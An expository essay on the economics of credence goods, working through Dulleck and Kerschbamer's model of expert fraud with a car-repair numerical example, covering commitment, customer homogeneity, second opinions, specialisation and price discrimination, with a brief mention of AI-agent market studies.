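# Commitment and customer homogeneity in the theory of credence goods, and their counterparts in AI training

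## What do the two assumptions say, and why does the standard result need them?

A credence good is a good or service whose seller knows better than the buyer which quality the buyer needs. Car repair is the usual example. A driver whose car has stopped cannot tell whether the engine needs oil or needs replacing, and the mechanic who diagnoses the problem also sells him the repair. Medical treatment, computer repair and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city are similar.

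Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence good", extending a classification by the economist Phillip Nelson. As Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) summarise that classification in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, buyers know all about ordinary goods such as petrol, must inspect search goods such as clothes, and learn about experience goods such as wine by consuming them. The buyer of a credence good may not know whether he got the right thing even after consuming it. Two definitions have grown out of the 1973 paper. In the first, which the theory below uses, the buyer does not know what he needs but can tell whether his problem has gone away. In the second, he knows what he wants, such as organic food or tuna caught without harm to dolphins, but cannot tell whether he got it.

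For a long time economists disagreed about whether a market can keep such sellers honest, and models that looked alike gave opposite answers. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) built a single simple model that reproduces most of the earlier results. Their main finding is that prices alone can remove every motive for fraud if a few conditions hold. One condition is that the customer must buy from the expert who made the diagnosis (commitment). Another is that all customers are alike in certain respects (homogeneity). They warn that some of their assumptions are less innocuous than they sound.

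The model is still the standard one. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an experiment on generative AI in expert markets, starts from it, as does *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), in which the traders are AI agents. A person who rates an AI system's answer without being able to check it fully is in a position somewhat like the driver's. How similar the two positions are depends on what the conditions mean in the original theory.

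### Three ways to cheat a customer

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, explain the possible frauds with the example of a leaking car cooler. If the cooler itself is broken and the mechanic replaces only the gasket, the car may run for some days and then leak again. This is undertreatment, and the work is wasted. If a new gasket would have been enough but the mechanic fits a whole new cooler, this is overtreatment. The car runs, but the customer gains nothing from the extra parts and labour. In the third fraud, overcharging, the mechanic correctly replaces the gasket but charges for a new cooler.

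At first, overcharging only moves money from the customer to the mechanic. It does damage later if people who fear it put off repairs or avoid mechanics altogether.

Which of these frauds a customer has to worry about depends on what he can check. Suppose a mechanic's customer cannot see what she did but will refuse to pay if the car does not run. She has no reason to overtreat him, because fitting an unneeded cooler costs her money, while adding one to the bill is free. Now suppose he follows the advice that opens Dulleck and Kerschbamer's article and asks her to put the replaced part in the trunk. A false bill becomes hard to get away with, so if she earns more on coolers than on gaskets, she now has a motive to fit a cooler whether he needs it or not.

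### The model, step by step

The customer's car has either a minor or a major problem. The minor repair costs the expert c1 and fixes only a minor problem. The major repair costs her more, c2, and fixes either. The customer knows only that his chance of having the major problem is h, and that a working car is worth v to him. The running example uses made-up numbers: v = 150, c1 = 20, c2 = 100, h = 1/2, and a cost to the customer of d = 5 for each visit to an expert. The formulas behind the results are Dulleck and Kerschbamer's.

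Before he pays anything, the customer's outcome is worth the following to him:

| | He needs the minor repair | He needs the major repair |
|---|---|---|
| He gets the minor repair | 150 | 0 |
| He gets the major repair | 150 | 150 |

In three of the four cases the car works and he is satisfied, but he cannot tell which of the three he is in. He learns what he needed and what he got only in the fourth case, at the top right, when he already has a car that does not run.

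Each expert first posts two prices, p1 for the minor repair and p2 for the major one, and does not haggle over them afterwards. The customer sees the prices and chooses an expert or stays at home. That expert examines the car, learns which repair it needs and recommends one of the two. In the general version of the model, the customer then accepts or refuses. If he refuses, he has already lost d, and he may take the car to a different expert and lose d again. If he accepts, the expert carries out a repair and charges for the one she recommended, even if she carried out the other one.

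The diagnosis cost d covers the customer's time and trouble and a fair fee for the expert's examination. The expert therefore makes no profit on diagnosis and earns only the markup, which is the price of a treatment minus its cost.

The model also has several unnamed premises. Diagnosis is always correct. An expert can serve any number of customers. Every repair is worth doing, since even the major one leaves 150 − 100 − 5 = 45 in the example. Customers know what each repair costs the expert, which the paper calls "obviously a very strong assumption". An expert who earns the same from either repair provides the right one, and everybody knows this. Much of the argument depends on this last premise, as the discussion of prices will show.

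### The four named assumptions

Two of the named assumptions limit what an expert can do. *Liability* rules out undertreatment, because she cannot provide the minor repair when the customer needs the major one. This removes the top right cell of the table. *Verifiability* rules out overcharging, because the customer can prove which repair he received (the row of the table), so she cannot charge for the major repair after providing the minor one. He still does not know which repair he needed (the column), and neither assumption rules out overtreatment.

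Liability and verifiability are both harder to achieve in practice than in theory. A bad repair may hold for a while, and a warranty long enough to catch it will also cover faults that the mechanic did not cause. Verifiability requires customers to be able to check what was done. Dulleck and Kerschbamer wonder how many drivers who receive an old part could tell whether it is an oil filter or an air filter, let alone whether it came from their own car. But the result needs only one of the two conditions.

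*Homogeneity* means that all customers have the same probability h of a major problem and put the same value v on a repair. Their actual problems can differ. In the example, about fifty of a hundred customers need the major repair and the rest need the minor one, but when they arrive, neither they nor the expert can tell who needs which. The assumption fails if some customers drive old cars and so have a higher h, or if some drive for a living and so have a higher v. The paper acknowledges that "strictly speaking Assumption H is never satisfied in practice", where Assumption H is homogeneity.

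*Commitment* means that a customer who has received a recommendation must be treated by the expert who gave it. This removes the step in the order of events above where he accepts or refuses.

Drivers are legally free to take their cars elsewhere after a mechanic's diagnosis, but Dulleck and Kerschbamer mean the commitment assumption as a shortcut for cases in which diagnosis and repair are much cheaper when the same person does both. They quote Darby and Karni, who observed that it is "easier to repair any damage while the transmission or belly is open" than to close everything up and start again elsewhere. A broken part inside a gearbox fits, because most of the work of replacing it is finding it. Surgery also fits, but prescribing and preparing drugs does not, since a patient can take a prescription to any pharmacy.

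In the model, d measures the strength of this tie. An expert must diagnose a car before treating it, so a customer who changes experts pays d a second time, and the larger d is, the less he gains by switching. In the example, d is only 5, while the costs of the two repairs differ by 80. The customer therefore has little reason to stay with the first expert unless he has to, which makes commitment a real restriction in this case.

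Balafoutas and Kerschbamer restate the condition so that it binds both sides. The customer must accept the recommended service, and the expert must provide a service at the price she posted beforehand. The expert's obligation already appeared in a 2006 footnote, under which an expert who agrees to examine a customer also agrees to treat him, even at a loss.

### The result, and two kinds of price list behind it

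Dulleck and Kerschbamer's Proposition 1 is that under homogeneity, commitment, and either liability or verifiability (or both), "market institutions solve the fraudulent expert problem at no cost". "At no cost" means that every customer gets exactly the repair he needs after a single diagnosis. Who receives the gains depends on whether experts compete.

The price lists that bring this about are quite different in the two cases.

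Suppose the customer can verify which repair was done but has no protection against an insufficient one. The expert cannot charge for a repair she did not do, so she sells whichever repair has the higher markup. If the markups are equal, she has no financial reason to prefer one repair over the other.

Suppose the minor repair is priced at 30, which gives the expert a markup of 10. If the major repair is priced at 105, its markup is 5, so she sells everybody the minor repair. Half the cars then do not run, and a customer's expected gain is 75 − 30 − 5 = 40. If the major repair is priced at 115, its markup is 15, so she sells it to everybody. All the cars run, and each customer gains 150 − 115 − 5 = 30. At a price of 110, both repairs earn her 10. She gains nothing from a wrong recommendation, so she gives the right one. The average price is then 70, and the customer's expected gain rises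 to 150 − 70 − 5 = 75.

Customers know the costs and see the prices, so they can work out before they visit how an expert with unequal markups will cheat. Unequal markups also earn her less than equal ones would. A list of 30 and 115 earns her 15 per customer. A list of 75 and 155 has equal markups of 55, so she is honest under it, and the average price is still 115. The customer is as well off as before, and the expert earns 40 more, which is what the unneeded major repairs had been costing her on average.

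If two or more experts compete, they undercut one another until the markup is zero. The minor repair then sells for 20 and the major one for 100, and the customer's expected gain is 150 − 60 − 5 = 85. A single expert keeps the markups on the two repairs equal and raises them until the customer is only just willing to come. That happens at a markup of v − d − c1 − h(c2 − c1), or 85, so she charges 105 and 185. Always selling the major repair would earn her at most 45 per customer, and always selling the minor one at most 50. She is honest because honest treatment produces a larger total gain and she keeps all of it.

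The result is fragile because the expert serves customers honestly at only one price difference, where she is indifferent between honesty and cheating. It therefore needs the premise that indifferent experts act honestly. Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit that without this premise other equilibria exist, in which customers believe that experts with equal markups mistreat people on purpose. They find these equilibria implausible, and the premise seems mild, since a slight dislike of cheating would have the same effect. Later work, including *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, also assumes that indifferent experts choose honesty. But relying on this premise means that a small error in the prices, or in what customers believe about costs, changes behaviour completely.

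The paper gives some examples of real sellers who may charge equal markups. Garages that set a standard time for each job and charge one hourly rate "might be interpreted" as doing so, and insurance brokers and travel agents earn similar margins across products. The paper also raises an objection to its own theory. Many people suspect that a garage would sell them an engine when a fuse was enough, even if they could see the engine and would refuse to pay for a car that did not run. According to the theory, this should not happen, because the garage should earn as much on the fuse as on the engine. But customers would not accept equal markups. In the example, the single expert charges 105 for a job that costs her 20, and most people would complain about her to others.

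A busy expert has less reason to recommend unneeded work, because replacing a sound engine takes time from another paying customer. If every job earns the same profit per hour, the expert gains nothing by recommending the wrong one, so customers accept a bigger margin on a longer job. This is the reason for the half-serious advice to choose an expert with a long queue.

**Liability leads to one constant price.** The customer is now sure that his car will run, but he cannot tell what the mechanic did to it. If she posts prices of 40 and 80, she will do the cheapest repair that works and charge 80 every time. Customers expect this, so they ignore the lower price and compare mechanics only by the higher one.

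Competing experts push that price down to the average cost of treatment, c1 + h(c2 − c1), which is 60. A single expert can charge v − d, or 145. In both cases the expert is paid the same whichever repair she does, so she avoids an unneeded major repair, which would cost her an extra 80. This result is more robust than the one with equal markups because, when choosing between repairs, she earns more from the right one, so we don't have to assume that she acts in the customer's interest when she is indifferent.

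Liability ensures the right repair at a competitive price, but it ensures a truthful diagnosis only if experts don't post a lower price that they never intend to charge. In the 2006 version, both posted prices are the same, so an expert gains nothing from a false diagnosis. Dulleck and colleagues instead treat the lower price as undetermined, since no expert ever charges it when it differs from the higher one. They therefore predict that sellers who post two different prices always overcharge, and *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* makes the same prediction. For example, an expert might post prices of 40 and 60, tell every customer that his car has a major problem, and charge 60. Payments and repairs would be the same as under a constant price of 60.

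Fixed taxi fares to the airport are a constant price of this sort. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also mention health maintenance organisations, American providers that treat their members for a set price per person. They acknowledge that this example only partly fits. A constant price rewards undertreatment when the provider isn't liable, and these organisations have sought relief from liability, sometimes successfully. They also attract complaints that they provide too little treatment.

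A constant price has another drawback, which comes from a 1995 model by Curtis Taylor. An owner who neglects his car pays no more than one who looks after it, so he has less reason to look after it. Equal markups avoid this problem because the owner of a badly worn car pays for the bigger repair.

The example in full, with the expert's profit averaged over both kinds of customer:

| | Prices under verifiability (minor, major) | Price under liability | Customer's expected gain | Expert's expected profit |
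|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing experts | 20, 100 | 60 | 85 | 0 |
| A single expert | 105, 185 | 145 | 0 | 85 |

The two columns of gains add up to 85 in every case. This is the total gain available from repairing a car, which is 150 minus an average repair cost of 60 and a diagnosis cost of 5.

If liability and verifiability both hold, experts have more freedom in setting prices. The only fraud left is overtreatment, which is unprofitable as long as the markup on the major repair is no higher than the markup on the minor one. Competing experts could then charge 20 for the minor repair and 100 for the major one, or 40 and 80, or 60 for either. If neither assumption holds, the expert always does the minor repair and charges for the major one. Competition brings the price down to 20, half the cars stay broken, and the customer's expected gain falls from 85 to 50. If his value v were below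 50, he would not come at all.

### Where homogeneity and commitment enter

In one of the four cases in the table, the standard result holds without either assumption. Where experts compete and repairs are verifiable, each repair sells at cost. A customer who is told he needs the major repair pays 100. Another expert would charge him the same, plus another 5 for the visit, so he has no reason to leave, whether or not he is committed. Differences between customers do no harm either, because an expert who sells everything at cost has no profit to increase by treating some of them worse.

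Homogeneity matters when an expert has market power because, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer say, it prevents price discrimination. The single expert in the example is honest because her customers' prospects are identical, so one price list takes the whole 85 from each of them, and cheating could only reduce that sum. If instead one customer has a 10 per cent chance of a major problem and another has a 90 per cent chance, honest treatment costs 28 on average for the first and 92 for the second. The expert could then gain 117 from the first but only 53 from the second, and no single markup captures both sums. She now has a motive to sort her customers by offering them different price lists. Since only equal markups lead to an honest diagnosis, some customers may not get one.

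Commitment matters most under the constant price. At 60, a customer with a minor problem pays 40 more than his repair costs and a customer with a major problem pays 40 less, so the first subsidises the second. Nobody objects beforehand, because each customer is equally likely to have either problem and the arrangement resembles fair insurance. Afterwards, the customer would like to get out of the deal if his problem is minor, and the seller would like to get out if it is major.

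The expert would, when the problem turns out to be major, since she loses 40 on the repair. This is why her half of the commitment is more than a formality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that if she may send customers away after the diagnosis, the competitive price rises from average cost to the full cost of a major repair, from 60 to 100 in the example. On their account treatment stays efficient, but the customer's gain drops from 85 to 45. (A single expert's price stays at 145, which covers either repair.)

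The customer's commitment matters in a similar way when a single expert charges equal markups. Her price for the major repair is 185, but a working car is worth only 150 to the customer, so if he is told he needs the major repair and is free to leave, he will.

When experts compete at a constant price, a rival can undercut them if customers may leave after the diagnosis. She can offer only minor repairs, for example at 30, and announce that anyone with a major problem should go elsewhere. Trying her first costs a customer 52.5 on average, including any second visit, compared with 65 for going straight to an expert who charges 60. So everyone tries her first. She keeps the customers with minor problems, and the experts who still charge 60 see only customers with major problems and lose 40 on each.

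## What happens when customers can seek a second opinion?

The rival who charges 30 for minor repairs and turns everyone else away is cheaper than she needs to be. Customers are still alike and cannot verify repairs, and the other garages are liable and charge 60 for any repair, so a customer who goes straight to one of them spends 65. If he tries the rival first, he spends 5 and has an even chance of either outcome. With a minor problem he pays her price, p1. With a major one he goes on to an ordinary garage and spends another 65. He is willing to try her first as long as

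5 + ½ × p1 + ½ × 65 ≤ 65,

which holds at any price up to 55. At 55 she earns 35 on every minor repair. Economists call this cream skimming.

The rival must treat any car she examines, so she cannot simply refuse major repairs. Instead, Dulleck and Kerschbamer have her post a price for them that no customer would accept. Here, any price above 65 is high enough, because the customer can get the repair elsewhere for 60 plus the cost of another visit. With these prices, she also has no reason to cheat. Liability rules out undertreatment, and if she told a customer with a minor problem that it was major, he would leave and she would lose the sale.

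Whether the rival can make money this way depends on d, the cost of a visit. Suppose d is 45. Going straight to an ordinary garage then costs a customer 105, while trying the rival first costs 45 + ½ × p1 + ½ × 105, where p1 is her price for a minor repair. The rival is the cheaper choice only if p1 is below 15, and customers are indifferent at exactly 15. Since a minor repair costs her 20, she would lose money at any price that attracts customers, so the constant price survives even though customers are free to leave.

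In general she attracts customers at any price up to c1 + h[(c2 − c1) − d/(1 − h)]. This covers her cost only if

d < (1 − h)(c2 − c1),

or 40 in the example. To see why, take a hundred customers. Under the constant price, the fifty with minor problems each pay 40 more than their repair costs. The rival can spare them that 40, but she sends the other fifty on a second visit that costs each of them d. No customer knows beforehand which group he will be in, so he weighs one against the other, and below 40 the saving is larger. (The article says at this point that a high d protects the equilibrium of "Lemma 1", which is the one with equal markups. Its calculation uses the constant price of Lemma 2, so this looks like a misprint.)

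So commitment need not be a separate assumption when a second diagnosis costs more than 40, because customers save nothing by leaving. If it costs less, the constant price works only when something else keeps them from leaving.

### Experts who specialise

With d at 5, nothing does. Garages that see only major problems have to charge 100, and garages that offer only minor repairs undercut one another until they charge 20. Wolinsky's *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (1993) showed that customers' search can lead experts to specialise like this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer reproduce his result as their Lemma 7, which requires at least four experts, two of each kind, so that if one changes her prices customers can still find her old offer elsewhere.

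The cheap experts post 20 for a minor repair and something above 105 for a major one. The expensive experts charge 100 for a major repair and always recommend it. Every customer starts with a cheap expert. If she tells him the problem is minor, he pays her 20. If she tells him it is major, he goes to an expensive expert and pays 100. His expected cost is

5 + ½ × 20 + ½ × (100 + 5) = 67.5,

compared with 65 under the constant price. The difference of 2.5 is h times d, because customers with major problems pay for a second examination that tells them nothing new. The loss is small here only because visits are cheap. Just below the threshold of 40 it would be almost 20 per customer.

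Nobody cheats anybody in this equilibrium, and every customer gets the right repair at cost. His second visit isn't really a second opinion, since he believes the first expert and leaves because of her price. (At exactly 20 she earns nothing from the repair anyway, so her honesty again needs the premise that indifferent experts tell the truth. Any small markup would give her a positive reason to.)

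All customers would be better off if the constant price came back, but no garage can bring it back alone. Suppose one garage offers any repair for 60. Customers would still try a cheap expert first, because that costs 5 and may save them 40, so only those with major problems would come to that garage. To get customers to come directly, it would have to charge less than 25, but its repairs cost 60 on average.

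Wolinsky's example is car repair, where some customers try a backyard garage first and go to a certified dealer if the problem turns out to be serious. According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, he also showed that specialisation is the only kind of equilibrium left when there are very many experts, experts set their own prices and a second visit is cheap. Where search and diagnosis are expensive, Wolinsky expects reputation to discipline experts instead. Trades where a second visit is cheap tend to give binding estimates before the work starts, while trades where search and diagnosis are expensive tend to send the bill afterwards.

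Customers sometimes benefit from the freedom to leave. When experts may send customers away after the diagnosis, a customer who has to stay gains only 45. If he may leave as well, the market can specialise, and he gains 82.5. A footnote in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's article gives the condition for this case as d < (1 − h)(c2 − c1)/h, which is d < 80 in the example. The example always meets it, because a major repair is worth doing only if d is below 50. The freedom to leave therefore raises the customer's gain by 37.5 when experts may send customers away, but lowers it by 2.5 when they must treat everyone they examine.

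### Overcharging when prices are fixed

Many drivers seek a second opinion because they suspect a lie, but experts don't lie in the specialisation equilibrium. They do in a 1987 model by Carolyn Pitchik and Andrew Schotter, which takes the payoffs as given instead of letting experts set prices. Dulleck and Kerschbamer rebuild that model as Lemma 6, assuming a legal rule that keeps the price of a major repair between c2 and c2 + d (100 to 105 here). They call the rule unrealistic. Regulated medical fees are perhaps the nearest real case.

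Suppose every expert charges 70 for a minor repair and 100 for a major one. Experts always report a major problem truthfully, since 70 would not cover the cost of repairing it. An expert who finds a minor problem claims with probability ω that it is major. A customer who hears "minor" accepts. A customer who hears "major" on his first visit accepts with probability α and otherwise goes to a second expert and accepts whatever that expert recommends.

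Experts and customers both have to be unpredictable. If experts never lied, nobody would pay for a second visit, and then every expert would lie. If customers always went for a second visit, lying would seldom be profitable. In equilibrium, experts sometimes lie and customers sometimes leave instead of accepting, each just often enough to make the other indifferent between their two choices.

For the customer, the cost of another visit must equal what he expects to save by it:

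d = (c2 − p1) × (1 − h)ω(1 − ω) / [h + (1 − h)ω]

With ω = 1/3, a customer who hears "major" has a 1 in 4 chance that his problem is really minor. If it is, a second expert will say so with probability 2/3. A second visit therefore gives him a 1 in 6 chance of saving 30. The expected saving is 5, which equals the cost of the visit. After a second "major", the chance that his problem is minor falls to 1 in 10. A third visit would save him only 2 on average, so he doesn't make one.

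For the expert with a minor case in front of her, the certain profit from honesty must equal the expected profit from a lie:

p1 − c1 = (c2 − c1) × [α + ω(1 − α)] / [1 + ω(1 − α)]

The expert earns 50 if she is honest, and 80 if she lies and the customer accepts. For lying and honesty to earn her the same on average, he must accept with probability 5/8. She can't tell whether he is on his first visit or his second. When α = 4/7, seven-eighths of the minor cases she sees are first visits, and four-sevenths of those customers accept. The other eighth are second visits, and those customers always accept. The overall probability of acceptance is therefore 7/8 × 4/7 + 1/8 = 5/8.

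These probabilities mean that 5 out of 21 customers with a minor problem end up paying 100 for a repair that costs 20. Side by side, the outcomes in the example are:

| | Customer's expected cost | Customer's expected gain | Experts' profit per customer | Customers who make a second visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant price of 60, customers committed | 65 | 85 | 0 | none |
| Specialised experts | 67.5 | 82.5 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
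| Overcharging at prices of 70 and 100 | 95 | 55 | 28.6 | 2 in 7 |

Repeated diagnosis wastes about 1.4 per customer under overcharging, compared with 2.5 under specialisation. Customers still do far worse under overcharging, because most of what they lose goes to the experts.

The equations have a second solution at the same prices, in which ω is 1/2 and α is 7/13. A "major" recommendation is then less believable, but the next expert is also less likely to be honest, so the chance of a saving is again 1 in 6. The model doesn't determine which of the two levels of fraud a market would reach.

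**Free prices destroy this equilibrium.** Suppose the legal rule no longer applies, and one expert posts a price above 105 for major repairs. Customers will reject her if she says "major", so she has no reason to say it falsely. If she charges p1 for minor repairs, visiting her first costs 5 + ½ × p1 + ½ × 105 on average, compared with the 95 that customers spend now. She therefore attracts everybody at any p1 below 75. Her rivals charge only 70 for the same minor repair, but customers pay her more because they can believe her. At just under 75, she earns about 27.5 per customer across the whole market, whereas two experts who shared the market before would each have earned about 14.3. Once other experts copy her, the market moves towards specialisation.

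Even with the legal rule, the equilibrium depends on customers expecting any expert who posts unusual prices to recommend the major repair to everyone, and therefore avoiding her. Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge that for some of these prices this expectation doesn't fit the rest of the equilibrium, so they claim only a "weak" equilibrium.

The equilibrium also seems to exist less often than the article says. According to footnote 59, whenever d < (1 − h)(c2 − c1), some price for the minor repair puts both probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. At h = 1/2 that would cover every d below 40, but the two equations appear to require a d below 10.

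The trouble is that the equations pull p1 in opposite directions. For a second visit to be worth much, the minor repair has to be cheap. But if it is too cheap, honesty earns so little that experts prefer to lie even if every first-time customer walks out. To rule that out, the second equation needs p1 − c1 to be greater than (c2 − c1)ω/(1 + ω). The saving from a truthful second opinion, c2 − p1, is then less than 80/(1 + ω). Putting this into the first equation with h = 1/2 gives

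d < 80 × ω(1 − ω)/(1 + ω)².

The right-hand side is largest at ω = 1/3, where it equals 10, so no price works at d = 20, for example. The gap between this limit and the footnote's narrows slowly as major problems become rarer. With h = 1/10, the limit is about 34, while the footnote gives 72.

This correction is not in the article but follows from its equations. It doesn't affect the example, since d is 5, or Lemma 7. But it means that fraud and second opinions coexist in a smaller range of markets than Lemma 6 suggests. Even at d = 5 there is little room, because customers would gain too little from a second visit if a minor repair were priced above about 71.

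### Customers who shop around for another reason

In the overcharging equilibrium, customers keep seeking other opinions because experts defraud them. Liu and Moriya (2025), in *Search in Credence Goods Markets*, trace this puzzle to Wolinsky. If prices are fixed and experts are interchangeable, honesty can last when a second visit is free, but not when it costs anything. Customers who expect the truth won't pay to check it, and without those checks experts have no reason to be honest.

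Liu and Moriya solve this by giving customers something else to look for. Doctors differ in manner and financial advisers in approach, and a customer finds out on arrival how well an expert suits him. If the fit is poor, he moves on, and he can come back later at no cost. If the next expert gives a different diagnosis, he learns that the first expert lied, even though he was only looking for a better fit. He then takes the cheaper offer, because they assume that the price difference outweighs any difference in fit.

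An expert who overcharges therefore keeps only those customers who come to her first and like her enough to stop. Let F be the chance that a given expert suits a customer too poorly for him to stop with her. A lying expert makes 1 − F times as many sales as an honest one, so honesty is an equilibrium if

(p2 − c1)/(p1 − c1) ≤ 1/(1 − F).

At prices of 70 and 100, a lie that the customer accepts earns 80 and honesty earns 50, so experts are honest only if 1 − F, the chance that a customer stops searching, is 5/8 or less. Suppose the value of fit to a customer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 28, and each visit costs 5. He stops if the fit is worth at least about 11, which happens about 60 per cent of the time. Lying then earns 0.6 × 80 = 48 for every 50 that honesty earns, so experts tell the truth.

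Suppose a booking platform now screens out every expert whose fit with the customer is worth less than 8. The customer becomes a little choosier and stops searching only when he finds a fit worth at least about 14, but he now finds one about 71 per cent of the time. Lying then earns an expert 57 for every 50 she would earn from honesty, so the honest equilibrium no longer exists. Liu and Moriya prove this result for any distribution in which good fits are at least as common as poor ones. It is plausible for other distributions too, because a customer who likes the first expert he meets doesn't go on to a second, whose opinion would also have checked the first one's honesty.

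This model also has an equilibrium in which every expert always claims a major problem, but adding experts can rule it out. If one expert tells the truth while the others lie, she is certain to win the customer, and her gain relative to her usual share grows with the number of rivals. With the numbers above and no screening, universal lying is an equilibrium for two or three experts, but with four or more, honesty is the only equilibrium in which all experts follow the same fixed rule.

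Price competition has the opposite effect, because it reduces the profit on minor repairs that makes honesty worthwhile. Experts in this version quote a price after the diagnosis, so none of them can advertise as a specialist. Liu and Moriya find that honesty can still survive if there are many experts, visits are cheap and very good fits are rare.

### Verifiable repairs, with and without posted prices

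When customers can verify the repair and see the prices beforehand, competition avoids all of these problems, because each repair sells at its own cost and a rival has no overcharged customers to lure away. A rival who offered only minor repairs would have to charge 15 or less to compensate customers for the risk of a second visit, but each repair costs her 20. Without liability, customers wouldn't trust her either, because she would sell the minor repair to people who needed the major one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer state in Lemma 8 that when customers are alike, experts can set their own prices and repairs are verifiable, the efficient equilibria remain without commitment.

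The lemma needs a qualification where liability also holds, since experts are then honest under a range of price lists, from 20 for a minor repair and 100 for a major one to 60 for either. Read literally, Lemma 8 allows all of them. But a rival can win customers for minor repairs by charging 5 less than everyone else, so she can profit whenever the others charge more than 25 for a minor repair. Only lists from 20 and 100 to 25 and 95 seem safe. This fits the article's own explanation that prices can be "close enough to marginal cost to deter cream skimming".

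These results depend in large part on posted prices, and many experts don't post any. *Searching for Treatment* (Obradovits and Plaickner, 2020) points out that experts regularly name a price only after the customer arrives, which gives them extra market power if going elsewhere is costly. *Search and Competition in Expert Markets* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies competition under these conditions. In its model, customers can verify the treatment and experts must solve the problem, so the only possible fraud is overtreatment. Some customers, called shoppers, can visit every expert at no cost, while the others, called searchers, pay for each visit after the first.

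Experts vary their prices unpredictably, because a low price wins the shoppers while a high price earns more from the searchers. When the cost of search is high, experts always recommend the major treatment for a minor problem. When it is somewhat lower, they do so only some of the time. When it is low enough, they are all honest, and both treatments earn the same expected profit, much as in the theory of equal markups.

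In the middle range of search costs, though, cheaper search can make cheating more common. A searcher who has heard "major" might gain from another visit because the next expert may be honest or may charge less. More cheating makes it less likely that the next expert is honest, but it also raises prices and spreads them out, which makes looking for a lower price more valuable. In equilibrium, the total gain from another visit must equal its cost. When cheating is rare, the loss of honest experts can outweigh the price effect, so more cheating lowers the gain. If search becomes cheaper, it then takes more cheating to bring the gain down to the new cost. When cheating is already common, the price effect can be stronger, and cheaper search reduces fraud.

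In this model, a low price for a major treatment shows that the customer needs it, while a high price is uninformative. This is because a cheating expert is unlikely to win a shopper, who will probably hear the truth from someone else, so she sets a high price and hopes for a searcher. Searchers never use their right to a second opinion, because experts set prices just low enough to keep them. They benefit only indirectly, from the comparisons that shoppers make.

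Cao and colleagues assume that an expert cannot publicly commit, before customers arrive, to treating only one kind of problem. They note that if she could, specialisation might remove the motive to cheat, as in Wolinsky's model. Verifiability protects customers fully when they can see prices in advance. Otherwise, it does so only if visits are cheap enough.

### When the first repair can fail

Every result so far for customers who cannot verify the repair has needed liability. Xu, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Less for More*, drop that assumption and ask what a customer does if the car still doesn't run after a repair he accepted. He can return to the same expert or pay more to find a new one. Prices are fixed, the major repair earns the expert more, and some experts are honest by nature while the rest maximise profit.

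When customers can seek a second opinion, a profit-seeking expert may cheat in both directions, selling major repairs for minor problems and minor repairs for major ones. The expert uses the second fraud to win the customer, who is glad to hear that his problem is small and accepts. When the repair fails, he usually comes back because that is cheaper than starting again elsewhere, and the expert sells him the major repair as well. Competition does little to prevent this, because the first sale makes him easier to keep.

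In this model, a larger share of honest experts can leave customers worse off, because customers become more willing to accept a diagnosis and the dishonest experts exploit this. Letting experts see a customer's earlier diagnoses reduces the undertreatment and can make the customer better off. In Liu and Moriya's model, by contrast, experts cannot see which other experts a customer has visited, so an expert who lies risks contradicting a diagnosis the customer has already heard.

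Diagnoses can also be wrong without any fraud. Baumann and Rasch (2023) let experts make honest mistakes and customers seek second opinions. If the mistakes concern minor problems, better diagnosis may not help. Experts may recommend unneeded major treatments more often, cancelling the improvement, while customers seek second opinions as often as before. In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (2003), experts must work to reach a correct diagnosis, and nobody can observe their effort. Customers therefore want another opinion partly to find out whether the first expert did the work.

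## What happens when customers differ?

So far we have assumed that every driver who comes to the garage has the same chance of a major problem, whether or not he is free to leave. In reality, drivers' chances differ, and drivers know something about their own. Someone who has skipped three services, for example, knows that his engine is probably in bad condition. Before she opens the bonnet, the mechanic knows that some of her customers are like him, but not which ones.

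We can isolate the effect of these differences by restoring commitment and having one expert serve the whole market, with verifiability but without liability. Each customer has his own h, which he knows but the expert doesn't. Across customers, h is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the average is still 1/2, and the other numbers are unchanged.

An honest repair then costs the expert 20 + 80h on average. After subtracting the 5 for the visit, the gain from serving a customer is 125 − 80h. This falls from 125 for a driver certain to have a minor problem to 45 for one certain to have a major problem, so every customer is worth serving. If all of them got the right repair, the average gain would be 85, the same as when they were all alike.

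### One price list for everybody

If the expert can post only one price list, equal markups still earn her the most. Selling everybody a major repair would bring in at most 45 per customer, and selling only minor repairs about 26.

With an equal markup of m, a customer comes if 125 − 80h is at least m. At a markup of 45 they all come and she earns 45 from each. If she raises the markup by 1, she earns 1 more from almost everybody and loses about one customer in 80, who was worth 45 to her. That loss averages only 0.56 per customer, so she keeps going. Her profit is

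m × (125 − m)/80,

which is largest at m = 62.5. The prices are then 82.5 and 162.5, and she earns 48.8 per customer in the market. Drivers with h above 0.78, about 22 per cent of the total, stay at home with broken cars, although repairing any one of those cars would produce a gain of at least 45.

This is Lemma 4 in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's article. They call it "the familiar monopoly-pricing inefficiency", and it isn't specific to credence goods. A monopolist who can't tell her customers apart accepts losing some of them to charge the rest more. This happens whenever c2 − c1 is greater than (v − d − c2) × f(1), where f(1) measures how many customers have an h close to 1. The condition holds in the example, since 80 is greater than 45. The customers who do come get an honest diagnosis and the right repair.

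### Worse advice at a lower price

Suppose the expert can post as many price lists as she likes, and each customer picks one before she examines his car. Ideally she would charge each customer his whole gain of 125 − 80h, but she can't see h. If she posted an honest list with a markup of 85 and another with a markup of 50 for drivers who find 85 too much, everybody would take the cheaper one. The cheaper list has to be worse in a way that matters more to the profitable customers, who have a low h.

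She can do this by leaving out the diagnosis. Alongside an honest list that charges 105 for a minor repair and 185 for a major one, she offers a major repair for a flat 145. Formally, the flat offer is a second price list on which the major repair carries the higher markup, so customers who choose it know that she will recommend the major repair whatever she finds. Under the honest list, a driver with a 10 per cent chance of a major problem expects to pay 113, so he declines the flat offer. A driver with a 90 per cent chance expects to pay 177, so he accepts it. Honest advice is worth most to people who probably have a minor problem, and someone who almost certainly needs the major repair gives up little by going without it.

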